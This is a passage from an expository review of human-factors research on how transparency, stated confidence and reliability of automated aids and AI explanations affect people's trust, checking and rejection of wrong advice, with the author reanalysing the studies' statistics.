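Correct rejection had no such complication, because a wrong plan always came with inaccurate information. On average, neither transparency nor reliability significantly affected how often people rejected wrong plans. With high transparency, people rejected 76 per cent of the less reliable aid's wrong plans and 65 per cent of the more reliable aid's. With medium transparency, they rejected 67 per cent of the more reliable aid's wrong plans and about the same share of the less reliable aid's.

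The drop from 76 to 65 per cent comes from a planned contrast, a comparison between two groups that the researchers chose before seeing the data. Planned contrasts can reveal a difference between two groups that an average over all four might hide. The evidence for this drop is fairly weak, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points and the reported p-value of 0.02 matches a one-sided test (a two-sided test would give 0.04).

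A significant drop under high transparency but not under medium doesn't establish that the two displays differ. The interaction tests that difference directly, and it was not significant (p = 0.12).

With medium transparency, there was no sign of the overreliance associated with a reliable aid. Gegoff and her colleagues say that high transparency did not mitigate this overreliance, but there was none to mitigate. The results are at least as consistent with high transparency helping people catch the unreliable aid's errors but not the reliable aid's.

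The apparent lack of benefit is uncertain. The reliable aid recommended the wrong plan on at most 12 missions per person, so individual scores were noisy. If scores varied as much with medium transparency as with high, the margin of error on the difference between 67 and 65 per cent is about 13 points either way, so the data are compatible with a benefit of 10 points.

### When a display changes trust

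The Recommender's reliability had a large effect on trust, though some of that effect may come from the instructions, which described one aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the other as "highly reliable". Transparency had no effect on trust, but people worked faster with the fuller display and found it more usable.

A later experiment with the same task had a different result. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), trust rose from 2.14 with medium information to 2.57 with high information. Neither experiment separated trust in the aid's record from trust in its reasoning, so their results can't show whether the two kinds of trust have opposite relationships with correct rejection.

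Errors can affect trust long after they happen. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, had people watch a simulated squad of soldiers and a small robot cross a training course while looking out for targets. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood events and did the wrong thing. The robot always showed its actions, the reasons for them and the outcomes it expected, and sometimes it also showed the logic behind its decisions.

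Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) reports that people who saw a robot make an error rated it as less reliable even if it made no further mistakes, and their ratings recovered only slowly. They also stayed less confident in those ratings for the rest of the trials. Showing more of the robot's logic did not prevent any of this. These people also found the robot less likable and less safe.

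A lasting drop can be a reasonable response to a mistake. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how reliable a robot is and treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After 10 correct actions, she should expect it to be right 92 per cent of the time, but only 83 per cent if one of the 10 was a mistake. After another 20 correct actions, those estimates become 97 and 94 per cent. The gap is smaller but remains, and the estimate that includes a mistake is also less certain (its standard deviation is 4.2 points instead of 3.0). The experiment found much the same pattern. To know whether people overreacted, one would have to compare their ratings with the robot's true reliability.

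People also did not supervise the robot better when their trust dropped. They had no recommendations to accept or reject. On the tasks they did have, neither reliability nor transparency affected how well they detected targets, how aware they were of the situation or how hard they felt they were working.

Transparency can also make trust fall. Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017), in *On the Dual Nature of Transparency and Reliability*, gave people a simulated coffee-manufacturing job with an automated system that was 65 or 95 per cent reliable. The system displayed either one or several lines of information about what it was doing. Low reliability reduced trust when people saw several lines, but not when they saw one. Kaltenbach and Dolgov suggest this is because people with the shorter display could correct problems easily and didn't understand the system's history well.

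If people notice only some of a system's errors, it looks more reliable than it is:

apparent reliability = 1 − (error rate × share of errors noticed)

Suppose people notice a fifth of a system's faults with a one-line display and all of them with a longer one. A system that is 65 per cent reliable then looks 93 per cent reliable with the short display and 65 per cent with the long one. A system that is 95 per cent reliable looks 99 per cent reliable with the short display and 95 per cent with the long one. The longer display lowers apparent reliability by 28 percentage points for the less reliable system and only 4 for the more reliable one. In this example, lower trust is better calibrated, and a designer who removed the extra lines to restore trust would be hiding the faults.

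This may help explain why transparency lowered trust in the coffee system but not in the Recommender or the squad robot. The Recommender's users learned after every mission whether it had been right, and people watching the robot could compare it with soldiers who never erred. Both groups could see errors without the fuller display. In the robot experiment, extra transparency raised trust only while the robot was collecting or filtering information, perhaps because an observer can't otherwise see that kind of work.

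The coffee result needs confirmation, however. Kaltenbach and Dolgov used two trust questionnaires, and the interaction appeared only on the positively worded items of one of them. A real effect on trust should normally show up more widely. Visible errors also can't explain the rise in trust in the 2025 vehicle experiment, where people received feedback too. They may simply have liked the better display.

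### Snow forecasts and simulated drivers

Showing an agent's data can expose an error only if the error is visible in the data. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments designed around this point. Participants decided whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if more than 6 inches of snow fell. They received an automated forecast that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, with or without the raw data.

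In the first experiment, with 208 people, forecast errors occurred because weather is hard to predict. The raw data agreed with the forecast even when it was wrong, so comparing the two could not reveal the mistake. In the second, with 163 people, the errors occurred because the forecasting algorithm had miscalculated, so the raw data could conflict with the forecast and reveal the mistake.

Higher reliability increased trust, dependence and accuracy. Transparency tended to help more when reliability was lower. This fits the Recommender results, but Short describes it only as a trend. Trust in the forecasts was high in every condition, possibly because people already use weather forecasts.

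People also tended to depend on the highly reliable forecast less than they should have, so underreliance is a risk with a good agent, as well as overreliance.

In *When to Trust the Machine*, a simulation study with no human participants, Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026) reported much stronger effects from crossing the two factors. They varied an automated driving assistant's reliability over three levels and its transparency over four, using 24,000 simulated agents that made 24 million decisions in total. Full transparency reduced the mismatch between trust and reliability by 42.5 per cent, and cut both overreliance and underreliance by more than a third.

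The researchers programmed the simulated agents to lose trust about three times as fast after an error as they gained it after a success, and this choice strongly affects the result. Under a simple rule like this, each success closes 10 per cent of the gap between an agent's trust and full trust, and each error removes 30 per cent of its trust. Trust then settles at around 75 per cent for an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time, and around 33 per cent for one that is right 60 per cent of the time. Unless something offsets the rule, such agents will trust an assistant less than its reliability warrants.

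A simulation also needs a rule for how a display affects an agent's trust, so the benefit of transparency in the results depends on the rule the programmers chose. Simulating more agents makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make it better evidence about drivers. The work is best treated as a set of predictions. One of them is that transparency helps most when reliability is high, but Short found the opposite trend with real people.

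### Does more transparency reduce overreliance?

In some experiments, transparency helped people reject an agent's wrong recommendations. In the first RoboLeader experiment, giving a reason for the recommendation raised correct rejections from 46 to 81 per cent. Van de Merwe and colleagues also describe research in which greater transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections. In the Recommender experiment, however, correct rejections did not increase overall.

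Different baselines could explain some of the disagreement. The RoboLeader experiment added a reason where there had been no explanation, whereas the Recommender experiment expanded a display that already compared the vehicles on every factor. If the first piece of reasoning produces most of transparency's effect, an experiment that starts from medium transparency will find little further effect.

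But this can't be the whole explanation. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) combined six experiments that used the vehicle task and compared low transparency with high. The low-transparency displays showed how important each factor was but not how the vehicles scored. High transparency made people faster, reduced their workload and raised their trust. It also made them better at telling right plans from wrong ones, but it didn't improve their rate of correct rejection.

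Signal detection theory explains how people can get better at judging plans without rejecting more of the wrong ones. Suppose they reject 67 per cent of wrong plans with either display, but the better display raises their correct acceptance from 88 to 94 per cent. Their sensitivity rises from 1.6 to 2.0, entirely because they accept more good plans. Their criterion also rises, from 0.37 to 0.56, which means they need more evidence before rejecting a plan.

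If they had kept their old criterion, they would have accepted 91 per cent of the right plans and rejected 74 per cent of the wrong ones. With an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, their overall accuracy would have been slightly lower, at 87.8 per cent instead of 88.6. Catching more errors this way would have been the better choice only if accepting a wrong plan did at least 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

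So transparency can improve decisions without reducing overreliance. People may be right to use it that way when wrongly accepting a plan and wrongly rejecting one are equally harmful. Where accepting a wrong plan could kill someone, the same behaviour would be a serious failing. Designers of such systems can't assume that people will use an added display to catch more errors.

In one of Tatasciore and colleagues' two new experiments, the fuller display did not improve sensitivity. It only made people more willing to agree with the aid, and they rejected slightly fewer wrong plans, though that decrease could be due to chance. Results for sensitivity were more encouraging in the other five experiments. All six used the same or a very similar task, so they don't show that displays fail to improve correct rejection in general.

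The task may be part of the reason. In the first RoboLeader experiment, a single message could show that the agent's only reason was wrong. In the vehicle task, people had to compare up to three adjustments with the map, find the wrong one, and work out whether it changed which vehicle was better. That task was closer to the second RoboLeader experiment, where people had to weigh several hazards and seeing the agent's reasons made almost no difference.

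### Do people look at the display, and do they understand it?

Suppose people reject 65 per cent of an agent's wrong plans. They might study the display every time and understand it well enough to catch 65 per cent of the errors. Or they might study it on only 70 per cent of the missions with a wrong plan, catching 90 per cent of those errors and almost none of the others. The correct rejection rate is the same in both cases, but people need a simpler display or more training in the first case and a reason to look at the display in the second.

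Gegoff and her colleagues think the Recommender's users looked less carefully when it was reliable. Decisions were fastest with the reliable aid and the fuller display, and under the checking rule, each check is less worthwhile when the aid has a good record. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether people didn't look or looked and didn't understand. Fast decisions could also mean the display was easy to read.

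Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people wanted the information by letting them choose whether to open the fuller display. The aid was right on 80 per cent of missions, and there was no penalty for opening the display. People opened it on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. Of the 161 participants, 33 never opened it and 16 opened it every time. In the first experiment, people opened it more often on missions they had rated as difficult, which suggests that many of them skipped it to save effort when they thought they didn't need help.

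When checking costs money, people may rely on a fuller display instead. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) let participants check an aid's advice with a calculator, for a financial penalty. With more transparency, participants used the calculator less and their decisions were no more accurate. Paying for fewer checks might be sensible, since they did no worse overall, but it would be a problem for a designer who wanted the display to encourage checking.

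Raising the stakes worked better in that experiment. When a wrong decision would cost them more money, people verified more advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, although they reported a higher workload. Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of incentive in their first experiment and found no effect on how often people rejected wrong advice or opened the display.

Receiving a recommendation might also make people examine the rest of the display less carefully. The 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues tested this with 96 students, who each saw the vehicle information both with and without a recommendation. They judged the accuracy of the information correctly 93 per cent of the time with a recommendation and 94 per cent without one. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to less than one extra mistake over 60 missions, so any neglect of the information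 was slight. However, the students had to judge its accuracy on every mission, which few real jobs require.

There is good evidence that some people look at a display without being able to use it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) found in *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* that transparency improved the use of automated advice only among people with a greater capacity to control their attention. Practice also matters. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, people who used the fuller display in their first 50 missions did no better than people who started with the basic one. In the last 50 missions, people using the fuller display showed better judgement and made faster decisions than those using the basic one. Short experiments with novices may therefore underestimate how much a display can help people who use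 it every day.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive-care doctors looked in a simulated hospital room. The doctors chose drug and fluid doses for a patient, then saw an AI recommendation with four explanations and could revise the doses. Some recommendations were safe and others deliberately unsafe.

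Unsafe recommendations drew more attention to the AI's screen, averaging 962 fixations (pauses of the gaze) compared with 704 for safe ones. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports the same pattern from a similar simulation, in which doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones but did not stop all of them.

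Doctors may not have needed the explanations to notice that something was wrong. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so an extreme recommendation would stand out. A novice using the Recommender has no such prior judgment to compare with its advice and may depend much more on the display. We therefore can't tell from the doctors' results whether the Recommender's users ignored the display.

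Asking people whether they used an explanation can't replace tracking their eyes. The doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it. Eye tracking also has limits, since a person can stare at a number without understanding it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), on AI-assisted reading of chest X-rays, proposes the more useful test of whether people return to the original evidence when the AI's output needs scrutiny. For the Recommender, that would mean recording whether someone who saw "24 + 4" on the display then looked at the storm on the map.

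## Confidence displays, stated error rates and what reviews of transparency find

The Recommender's fuller display showed the reasons behind each recommendation. Researchers also use "transparency" to mean showing people the agent's confidence in a particular recommendation, its overall error rate, or a general account of how it works.

| What people see | Example | What a dispatcher can do with it | Kind of trust it mainly supports |
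|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one recommendation | "North road chosen because of fog on the valley road" | Check the claim against what she knows | Transparency-based |
| Confidence in one recommendation | "60 per cent confident in this route" | Decide how closely to check this route | Reliability-based |
| Overall error rate | "One route in ten is wrong" | Decide how much checking the agent needs in general | Reliability-based |
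| General account of the system | "The planner considers distance, fuel and weather, but not bridge closures" | Anticipate which kinds of error it will make | Transparency-based |

Confidence is the hardest of these to classify. It resembles the uncertainty information at level 3 of the SAT model, but the dispatcher can't check "60 per cent" against a map. She can only keep a separate track record of how often routes with that label turn out to be right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, also treat confidence as distinct from transparency, because it describes an agent's statistical uncertainty rather than its inner workings.

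If the agent's error rate has been published and comes from tests on roads like hers, the dispatcher could learn on her first day how often it errs, without having to build up a record herself.

Unlike an overall error rate, a confidence score varies from route to route, but it depends on the information the agent has. An agent with no report that a bridge is closed may show 95 per cent confidence in a route across it. In that case, a general account of what the agent does not take into account would be more useful than the score.

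When there are two options and both mistakes are equally bad, low confidence justifies rejecting a recommendation outright only if it is below 50 per cent. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested an aid that helped pilots make decisions about ice on their aircraft. The aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, which was a good strategy on average but meant rejecting that advice even when it was right.

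### Crossing confidence with reasons

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft used the vehicle task again to test a Recommender whose confidence never fell that low. It was right on 75 per cent of missions. Each of 131 students completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a fuller one that showed how the Recommender calculated its scores. For 67 of the students, every recommendation also carried the label "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers explained that these meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the labels were accurate.

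The table gives the results, with accuracy calculated from the two rates and the Recommender's reliability. A higher criterion again means more readiness to accept.

| | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 86% | 72% | 1.81 | 0.25 | 83% |
| Fuller display | 91% | 73% | 2.15 | 0.39 | 87% |
| No confidence labels | 88% | 73% | 1.99 | 0.31 | 84% |
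| Confidence labels | 89% | 72% | 1.98 | 0.33 | 85% |
| Labelled "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | 0.23 | 82% |
| Labelled "highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | 0.53 | 88% |

The fuller display improved accuracy only by increasing correct acceptances. Its effect, measured in partial eta squared (where 0.06 counts as medium and 0.14 as large), was 0.34 on correct acceptance, 0.16 on sensitivity and 0.18 on the criterion. People also decided about a second faster, reported slightly less workload and trusted the Recommender a little more.

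On average, confidence labels made no significant difference to any of these measures, but people clearly used them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, people rejected more of its wrong plans and also more of its right ones (partial eta squared was 0.23 for each). They took 12.0 seconds to make a correct decision instead of 10.3. The criterion shifted greatly (an effect of 0.47), while sensitivity stayed about the same. The labels therefore affected people much as a good or bad record does, but one recommendation at a time.

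People were right to move their criterion, but they didn't move it far enough. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion for people with this sensitivity is about 0.2 when the Recommender is 60 per cent reliable and 1.2 when it is 90 per cent reliable. They used 0.23 and 0.53, so they were much too ready to disagree with highly confident recommendations. They would have scored 90 per cent on these by accepting them all, but with the basic display they scored only about 86 per cent, so their review made the results worse.

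Even someone who used the labels perfectly would have gained little. With a sensitivity of 2.0, the best possible accuracy is 87.3 per cent without labels and 88.8 per cent with them, and a person who reached 88.8 per cent would catch only about 46 per cent of the wrong plans labelled "highly confident". An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain of 1.5 percentage points, so the result is poor evidence that confidence labels are useless in general. If the labels had separated recommendations that were 99 per cent reliable from those that were 51 per cent reliable, the best possible accuracy would have been 91.6 per cent.

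The researchers had hoped that low confidence would prompt people to study the fuller display, but the fuller display didn't help them catch more errors. On somewhat confident recommendations, people rejected 74 per cent of wrong plans with the basic display and 75 per cent with the fuller one. They knew that four in ten of these recommendations were wrong, and they took more time over them. This counts somewhat against the idea that people miss the Recommender's errors only because they don't bother to look.

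But no one could use the labels to find the source of an error, because the researchers had assigned them to missions at random, keeping only the proportions of right and wrong advice fixed. A real routing agent might lower its confidence because its last report on a bridge was old. If it showed that reason beside the confidence number, the dispatcher would know to call someone about the bridge.

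Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn that the fuller display made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender. But if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the shift in people's criterion from 0.25 to 0.39 brought them closer to the best value, which was between 0.5 and 0.6.

Showing an aid's confidence may be more useful to people who are short of time. Earlier experiments by Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from showing an aid's certainty to people judging whether images contained more blue or orange dots. Experiments with graded alarms did find benefits, and their participants also had a second task. Suppose a dispatcher can check only half of 100 routes, 25 of which are bad. If she picks routes at random, she can expect to check 12 or 13 bad ones. If she has labels as accurate as the Recommender's and checks the 50 "somewhat confident" routes, she can expect to check 20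 bad ones.

### Explaining the rules behind a ship's turns

Pharmer and colleagues studied both confidence and a general account of the system in their two ship experiments. Students steered a ship to avoid a collision, and an aid called Caskade recommended which way to turn. The navigation rules they had learned favoured turning right, to pass behind the other ship. In an earlier study, people had often rejected Caskade's advice to turn left, even though a left turn was sometimes safer.

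For the first experiment, with 72 students, the researchers added the navigation rules to Caskade's calculation. Caskade now gave each turn three penalties, each from 0 to 1, for passing too close to the other ship, straying from the original course and breaking the rules. It recommended the turn with the lower total. If a right turn scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0 (total 1.4) and a left turn scored 0.1, 0.1 and 1 (total 1.2), Caskade would recommend turning left. The researchers told students which factors Caskade considered but not how it combined them.

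Students followed 61 per cent of correct recommendations to turn left, up from 48 per cent in the earlier study, and 68 per cent of wrong recommendations, down from 85 per cent. The increase makes sense, because people who know that an aid considers the rules can assume that safety or efficiency outweighed the rule, when they might otherwise take a left turn for an oversight. Why this knowledge would help them notice wrong advice is less clear, and each student saw only four wrong recommendations.

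The evidence for the instructions comes from comparing two separate studies, with no randomly assigned control group and so no standardised effect size. The aid also changed along with the instructions. Pharmer and colleagues give the earlier rate of following left-turn advice as 48 per cent in their results but 63 per cent in their introduction. The two figures may cover different sets of trials, but if 63 per cent is the right comparison, there was no improvement. It is also unclear whether people steered more safely. The researchers report a safety benefit when they discuss the first experiment, but conclude in their general discussion that the distances between ships were no better than before.

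The second experiment is a fairer test, this time of showing confidence. All 56 students received the general account, and half also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. Caskade was right on 75 per cent of its recommendations to turn.

| Experiment 2 | With confidence | Without confidence | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice to turn | 76% | 75% | 0.15 |
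| Followed wrong advice to turn | 61% | 51% | 0.29 |
| Trust (out of 10) | 7.2 | 8.1 | 0.38 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. If anything, the students who saw confidence figures caught fewer errors. But the sample was so small that the true difference could be anywhere from 8 percentage points in their favour to 26 against them. The experiment shows no sign of a benefit, but it can't rule one out.

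Caskade's displayed confidence only roughly matched its accuracy. On the hardest problems it displayed 65 to 69 per cent confidence and was right 59 per cent of the time, which is fairly close. On the easiest it displayed 75 to 80 per cent and was never wrong, so a student who believed the display would have kept doubting advice that was always correct.

The display may also have repeated what students could already see, because Caskade's confidence depended on how difficult the problem was. Across both groups, students followed its advice on 81 per cent of easy problems, 73 per cent of moderate ones and 64 per cent of hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues had expected students to rely on Caskade more when a problem was hard. They suggest that students learned from feedback that Caskade made more mistakes on hard problems.

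### What the reviews find on average

Reviewers generally conclude that transparency helps, although they draw on very different sets of experiments. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft reviewed five experiments in 2020. They found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation more accurately. They also found a possible increase in workload, but the evidence for it was pupil size in a single study. More transparency did not consistently produce better results.

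Van de Merwe and colleagues narrowed 1,714 search results to 17 experiments, with 10 to 176 participants each. None found that transparency made people's decisions less accurate, though some found no improvement. Only two found that it increased workload. Effects on speed were mixed. When people had to respond to an agent's proposals, transparency made them faster in two experiments, slowed them in one, and made no difference in another.

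The largest of these reviews, a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), drew on 81 studies. Short reports its average effects in standard deviations.

| Effect of more transparency on | All conditions | Routine operation | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

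These are mostly large effects. An error rate 0.99 standard deviations lower means the average person with more transparency had a lower error rate than about 84 per cent of people with less. The meta-analysis also found a medium-sized improvement in speed.

In the last column, where the automation failed, transparency increased dependence the most and reduced errors the least. If dependence includes accepting wrong advice, part of the increase is overreliance. But the averages for dependence and errors may come from different experiments, so we can't conclude that the same people depended more on failing automation and still made fewer mistakes.

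Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi was more sceptical. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023), she argued that many of the experiments are too different to combine. She grouped them by whether the fuller display added one, two, or more than two kinds of information. Of 46 eligible experiments, 30 measured task performance, but one of her analyses could include only ten studies. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she reports that those ten don't justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average.

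Finding no average benefit in ten studies doesn't contradict a benefit in 81. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Her point about the spread of results is more useful for designers. Suppose transparency improves performance by 0.5 standard deviations on average, but its true effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5. Transparency would then worsen performance in about one in six systems, even if researchers knew the average precisely.

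The effect of transparency can depend heavily on the system, as research on nuclear power stations shows. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments in which Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed control-room operators. When displays showed what automation was doing to individual components, operators responded faster to problems and reported a lower workload. In the third experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities. Those screens brought no clear benefit, and operators became worse at noticing when the plant deviated from normal. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to watch both the agent and the plant, and that the extra screens distracted them.

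Newer findings on transparency have mostly been favourable. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's dissertation, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance, but not workload, when people supervised ships that avoid collisions autonomously. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), more transparency improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. Feedback designed to calibrate people's trust did not improve accuracy or make transparency more effective.

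Few of these results show whether transparency helps people reject bad advice. People had to respond to proposals in only 6 of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review. The reviewers cite three experiments in which transparency improved both correct acceptance and correct rejection, and one in which it improved neither, but elsewhere they describe two of those three only in terms of overall accuracy. Accuracy can rise without people catching more errors, as it did in the 2024 vehicle experiment, so an average effect on accuracy doesn't show whether people reject more bad advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which a more transparent display made people worse at telling good advice from bad and less likely to reject bad advice.

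## Explanations from machine-learning systems and language models

A route planner that weighs distance, fuel and fog can display those factors. A machine-learning system is harder to explain because it learns patterns from examples, and its designers may not know why it gave a particular answer. To help explain an answer, researchers often highlight the parts of the input that seem to have influenced it most, such as certain words in a review. Language models can also write an explanation in ordinary prose.

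Suppose a routing agent built on a language model tells the dispatcher, "The north road is the safer choice today. Visibility in the valley is poor, and the north road has a good maintenance record for heavy vehicles." She may take these reasons as a sign of competence, as she might if they came from a colleague, and approve the route without checking any of them. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that citations, orderly structure and a confident tone can make a language model's text look like an expert's, and that invented facts appear in the same fluent style as true ones.

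She might also read the explanation closely and find it persuasive because it mentions only facts that favour the north road. Either way, she becomes more willing to accept the route but no better at telling whether it is good.

### More acceptance, right or wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in many of the early experiments where explanations from machine-learning systems seemed to help people decide, the AI was far more accurate than the people. In one test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their score, even if they had stopped judging the reviews themselves.

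Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, and the others answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions. After screening, each condition had about 100 people.

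On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent working alone, 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlights for that answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

This result combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When an AI is right 84 per cent of the time, a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy on its right answers offsets a loss of about five points on its wrong ones. People can therefore get noticeably worse at catching errors while their overall accuracy stays the same.

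The book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few obvious mistakes. In a sample of written comments, 30 per cent of the people judging books said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 per cent of those answering law questions.

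The comments also suggest that few people used explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Of roughly 330 people in the sample who had seen explanations, 138 mentioned using them, but only 17 said they used them for this purpose. Another 29 used them to read faster, which risks misjudging a review that starts positive and ends negative.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was less confident than usual. On each set of reviews, this applied to 25 answers, including seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often on these answers, but their final accuracy did not improve. One difficulty is that the other 18 answers were right, so disagreeing indiscriminately would introduce more errors than it corrected.

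### Explanations that make checking cheaper

People may have a good reason to skip an explanation if reading it takes as much effort as doing the task, because the explanation then makes checking no easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested that many earlier explanations had failed for this reason, and tested the idea in five online studies with 731 people.

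Participants had to find which of four exits was the way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in mazes of 10 squares by 10, which they could easily solve themselves, or in mazes of 25 by 25. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. The estimated effect, apparently in log-odds, was 1.74 (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 2.76). Someone who would otherwise accept half the wrong answers would accept about 15 per cent of them with the path (6 to 29 per cent, given the interval). Overall accuracy in these large mazes also rose, so people weren't just rejecting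 everything.

Another group received the same path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted about as many wrong answers as people who had no explanation. The directions contained all the information needed to find the mistake, but people had to trace each step through the maze to find it.

These results fit the checking rule, because the highlighted path made checking easy enough to be worthwhile and the written directions didn't. A further study, with 114 people, instead varied how much people lost by accepting a wrong answer. They accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

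In the clearest display, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. This display is a poor model for real systems, though, because software that can tell where a path crosses a wall could discard the path without human help. A dispatcher is most useful for errors that the software can't detect.

### Can the person verify the answer?

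Fok and Weld (2023), two of Bansal's co-authors, later offered a general account of these results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argued that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Some problems, such as large mazes, are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check, so a highlighted path through a maze is a useful explanation.

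Fok and Weld compared 29 results from published research, looking for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They judged that 24 of the explanations did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of those cases, the team failed to beat its better member. In the other 3, the team beat both members, but it also did so without the explanation. In all 5 cases where the explanation did allow verification, the team beat both members. This match is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public.

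Whether an explanation lets a person check an answer depends on the question as well as the display. A highlighted path shows that an exit is reachable, but to check that it is the nearest one, a person would need to see the shortest path to every exit. Similarly, a line on a map can show the dispatcher that the north road reaches the depot, but she needs the arrival times for the other roads to judge whether it is the fastest.

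Highlighted text varies just as much in how well it helps people verify an answer. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that he was born in Ulm is enough. A highlighted phrase about wonderful special effects is not enough to show that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The phrase would then be a plausible reason for a wrong answer. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, no explanation could verify the answer in advance.

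Verifying an answer can also show people that it is wrong without showing them the right one. A dispatcher who catches a bad route, for example, still has to find a good one. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that chooses from 1,000 labels for each image and is right 10 per cent of the time, and two people who can always tell when it is right. Working alone, one person labels 80 per cent of images correctly and the other 50 per cent. With the AI they reach only 82 and 55 per cent, because they still have to label the images it gets wrong.

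This account explains why a short reason worked in the first RoboLeader experiment, where a single message could refute it. It also gives a more useful goal than making explanations convincing. In Bansal's experiments, 70 per cent of people judging beer reviews found the AI's help useful when it came with explanations written by a person, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. However, the explanations written by a person didn't make people significantly more accurate.

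### Sources and tone in chatbot answers

Many chatbots now link to their sources, which should make their answers easier to verify. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people use these links. In their experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice factual questions with help from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One question was which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones, all with working links. People could also search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

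Participants rarely opened the chatbot's links, which made up about 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages they visited. For most people, checking depended little on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

The researchers analysed right and wrong answers separately. The table shows, in log-odds, how various factors were related to accepting each kind. An increase of 0.7 would raise a person's acceptance rate from half of the answers to about two thirds.

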